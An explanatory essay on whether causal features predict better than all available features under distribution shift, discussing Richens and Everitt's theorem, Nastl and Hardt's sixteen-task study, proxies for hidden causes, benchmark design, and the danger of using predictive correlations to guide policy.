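The proof finds the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a traveller in the dry climate must decide whether to carry an umbrella, without looking at the sky or at her perfect barometer. Carrying it costs 1 and getting wet without it costs 5, so she should carry it if the chance of rain is above 0.2. We tell her that with probability q someone will hold the barometer's needle at "low", and that otherwise some device will keep the day dry. If r is the chance of rain when the needle is held at "low", the total chance of rain is qr, and she should start carrying the umbrella when

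q = 0.2/r

The true value of r is 0.24, so an ideal traveller switches when q is about 0.83. A traveller who thought a low reading causes rain would take r to be 0.8 and switch at 0.25. We can therefore work out r from her decisions alone. If we repeat the test with the needle held at "high" and she switches at the same point, she treats the reading as having no effect on rain. The full proof does this for one variable at a time while holding the others fixed, starting with those that directly affect the outcome and working back through their causes.

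A traveller who switches at 0.25 carries the umbrella when q is 0.5, for a loss of 1, although leaving it at home would give an average loss of only 0.6. An agent with little regret must therefore switch at nearly the right points. Richens and Everitt show that when the regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow at most in proportion to it, though the recovered model may omit weak causal relations. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to keep regret low.

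"Learned" has a weak meaning in this theorem. A table of the best decision for every shift would qualify, because someone could reconstruct the causal model from it, even if nothing in the agent resembled a causal graph. The theorem also assumes that the agent can handle a very demanding set of shifts. A traveller with a perfect barometer who only moves between the dry and the wet climate can make ideal decisions without knowing whether barometers cause rain. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts need only part of the causal model.

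The theorem also does not imply that predictions should use only causes. A traveller with a correct causal model would consult her barometer on ordinary days and ignore it when told that the needle was stuck. She needs causal knowledge to decide when a non-causal feature, such as the barometer reading, is useful.

### A test on sixteen datasets

The theory leaves open whether causal features predict better under the changes that real data contain. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task was to predict a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a person had been diagnosed with diabetes. They used data from several environments, such as different groups of people, and kept some environments for testing.

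They used published research and a medical practitioner's advice to sort the features. They counted a feature as *causal* only if it almost certainly affected the target and it was hard to argue that the target affected it. The wider *arguably causal* group also included features that plausibly affected the target or might both affect it and be affected by it. In five tasks they also identified *anti-causal* features, which are effects of the target. For diabetes, 4 of the 25 features were causal (education, former smoking, sex and marital status), and 17 were at least arguably causal, including obesity and diet. Six were anti-causal, including high blood pressure and health insurance.

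After training about 42,000 models, they found the following:

| Result | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| All features gave the highest accuracy in both old and new environments, within the margin of error | 16 of 16 |
| Accuracy fell significantly less in new environments with all features than with causal ones | 7 of 16 |
| Models with only causal features gave nearly everyone the most common answer | 7 of 16 |
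| Adding anti-causal features to causal ones improved accuracy in new environments | 5 of 5 |
| Causal methods such as invariant risk minimization beat ordinary training on arguably causal features | 0 of 8 |

Models using only causal features lost less accuracy than models using the full set in just one task, predicting deaths in hospital, and there the model just predicted the majority outcome. Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of features per task. The only subsets that did significantly better than the full set were a few in the task of predicting whether students would answer a question correctly. Those subsets all left out the skill that the question tested, which is clearly a cause of the answer.

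The strictest comparison partly reflects the number of features used. In two hospital tasks, only 5 of 7,491 features counted as causal, so their poor predictions are unsurprising. The wider group of features is a fairer test. Its accuracy fell about as much as the full set's in 15 of the 16 tasks, so even there causal features had no clear advantage in stability. Nastl and Hardt claim only that the theory's assumptions are unlikely to hold for data of this kind, not that they have refuted the theory.

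### Why non-causal features can help

One of those assumptions is that the data include every direct cause of the target. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, show what can happen when a cause is missing. In their example, C₁ is a hidden cause, C₂ is a recorded one, and X is a non-causal feature that carries information about C₁:

Y := C₁ + C₂ + noise

X := C₁ − C₂ + noise

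C₁, C₂ and both noise terms are independent, with variance 1. X serves as a *proxy* for the hidden cause, just as a barometer does when nobody has recorded the air pressure. If there are no shifts in the training data, the best predictor from C₂ alone is C₂, and the best predictor from both features is (3C₂ + X)/2. Their mean squared errors in new environments are:

| What changes | C₂ alone | C₂ and the proxy |
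|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1.5 |
| The average of the hidden cause rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| The proxy gains noise of variance 1 | 2 | 1.75 |
| The proxy gains noise of variance 9 | 2 | 3.75 |

When the hidden cause changes, the non-causal feature makes the prediction more robust because it is a proxy for that cause and partly follows the change. The feature makes the prediction worse only when something disturbs the proxy itself, and in this example the added noise must have a variance above 2. Zuo and Wang mention laboratory measurements, which are proxies for a patient's physical state and can become weaker proxies when measurement practice changes.

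In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) also explain Nastl and Hardt's results by hidden variables, specifically ones that affect both the features and the target and whose distribution differs between environments. In one of their simulations, the target rises with a feature within every environment, but a regression on the pooled data shows it falling. Methods designed to find invariant relations, including invariant risk minimization, produce a similar error. Adding summaries of each environment, or a proxy for the hidden cause, reduces the error. Reddy and colleagues also report signs of such hidden causes in real tabular benchmarks. This makes their explanation plausible but doesn't show how much hidden causes contribute to the result in each of the 16 tasks.

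Nastl and Hardt suggest a simpler possibility, that the environments contain the same kinds of cases in different proportions. If people with the same recorded features have the same chance of diabetes in two places, the best predictor that uses all the features is the same in both, whether or not those features cause diabetes.

### Do the datasets contain the shifts that matter?

Defenders of causal features reply that most benchmarks never test the problem these features guard against, which is that misleading correlations can change. Zuo and Wang attribute this argument to Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), who hold that many benchmarks favour ordinary training because the misleading correlations in the training data still hold in the test data. *Spawrious* (2023) made a similar criticism of image datasets. In one set of satellite photographs, for example, the test images come from later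 years, but they don't reverse the correlations between region and label found in the training images.

Ordinary training fails badly when researchers reverse a correlation, as it did on Colored MNIST. On a version of that test, a method in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reached 69.7% accuracy by rebalancing the data to weaken the link between colour and label. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulated a reversal in the correlation between the target and a feature that shared a cause with it. The error of a predictor that used all the features rose about eighteenfold, while that of the causal predictor hardly changed.

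The researchers built the reversals into these experiments, so the results show how much damage a reversal does but not how often one occurs. Nastl and Hardt answer that it is up to those who recommend causal methods to find real datasets where the methods succeed. They name two candidates from earlier research: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals, and predicting deaths in hospital after a change of record-keeping system.

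Even a reversal doesn't guarantee that specialised methods will do well. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial correlations to clinical data. Methods designed for new environments clearly beat ordinary training only when the misleading correlation was extreme, and they still did much worse than a model that ignored it would have.

*CAFE* (2026) reports a result that seems to favour causal features. Its program uses an estimated causal graph to build new features from old ones. On American census data, the program's predictors kept 91–95% of their performance when tested in other states or a later year. In two of three tests, a competing method that built features from correlations did worse than a predictor that used the original features unchanged. This is evidence against building features from correlations alone, but it doesn't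 contradict Nastl and Hardt, who compared subsets of the original features.

#### What ordinary training learns from varied data

The training data also affect how much an ordinarily trained model relies on misleading features. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) tested this with Colored MNIST. The model still failed when the relation between colour and label reversed, even after training on an additional environment with the usual relation. Adding a training environment with the reversed relation instead brought the worst accuracy much closer to the typical accuracy.

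*Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* (Zheng and Teng, 2026) argues more generally that large differences between training environments bring ordinary training close to invariant prediction. In the example with X₁ and X₂, for instance, if v is 1 in half of the training data and 99 in the other half, an ordinary regression on all of it gives X₂ a weight of only 1/51. But the weight would also be 1/51 if v were 50 throughout, so it is small here because X₂ is unreliable, not because the environments differ.

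The advantage of specialised methods can also shrink with more data. In one Colored MNIST experiment by Zhou and colleagues, invariant risk minimization was three percentage points more accurate than ordinary training with 500 images, but only one point more accurate with 2,000. They suggest that specialised methods work best when the misleading signal is simple and changes strongly, as colour does here, and help less when many subtle things change at once.

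Both sides accept the mathematics but disagree about which changes are common in practice. For predictions about people in a different state or year, the 16 tasks are the best evidence here, and they support using every feature. They provide little evidence about rarer events, such as a new measuring instrument, that could break a relation which has held everywhere so far.

### Choosing features for a forecast

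The choice therefore depends on whether the expected change will preserve the non-causal relation. A forecaster without records of air pressure should use a perfect barometer in both the dry and the wet climate. If the needle might jam unnoticed, it would be safer to give the reading less weight or leave it out.

Sometimes it is possible to detect from the features alone that a relation has broken, before the true values of the target are known. In Zuo and Wang's example, extra noise in the proxy increases its variance and weakens its correlation with C₂. Their method learns from earlier environments which of these signs mean that a proxy has become unreliable, and drops the proxy when they appear. It improved predictions in simulations and two real applications, though only slightly in one of them, predicting income from census data. The method needs training environments in which some proxies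 have failed. It can't work when a change in the hidden cause affects the features in the same way as a fault in the proxy, because it should keep the proxy in the first case but drop it in the second.

### When the prediction guides an action

An accurate forecast can still be a bad guide to action. Nastl and Hardt classify health insurance as an effect of diabetes, because the cost of treatment encourages people with the disease to get insured. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people in every 1,000 have diabetes. Of these, 95 have insurance, as do 720 of the other 900. The share of people with diabetes is then

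With insurance: 95/815 ≈ 11.7%

Without insurance: 5/185 ≈ 2.7%

A clinic could use this relation to help decide whom to test for diabetes. Testing people doesn't change who has insurance, so the prediction remains accurate.

Now suppose a government is considering ending a subsidy for health insurance, and a naive adviser uses the same model to predict the effect on diabetes. If everyone lost their insurance, the model would predict 27 cases per 1,000 people instead of 100. In fact there would still be at least 100, and none of those people would have insurance to pay for treatment. The advice would be just as harmful if the relation had held in every country and year on record, because the policy changes insurance without first changing who has diabetes.

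The policy might even appear to work. Nastl and Hardt's data record diagnoses, and people without insurance may see doctors less often. Diagnoses could then fall without the disease becoming less common, and the government might take the drop as confirmation of the forecast.

Bühlmann describes a real test of predictions about actions, which used measurements of the activity of 6,170 yeast genes. The measurements came from 160 samples of normal yeast and 1,479 samples in which biologists had deleted one gene. The task was to predict which deletions would strongly change another gene's activity, using data that did not include those deletions. Invariant causal prediction's five most confident predictions were all correct, as were seven of its first nine. Only one other method, which also relied on invariance, did better than random guessing. Unlike Nastl and Hardt's data, the training data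 already included many interventions of the kind to be predicted, which gave both methods an advantage. Even so, invariant causal prediction found very few effects, reporting only eight at a strict level of significance, of which six were correct.
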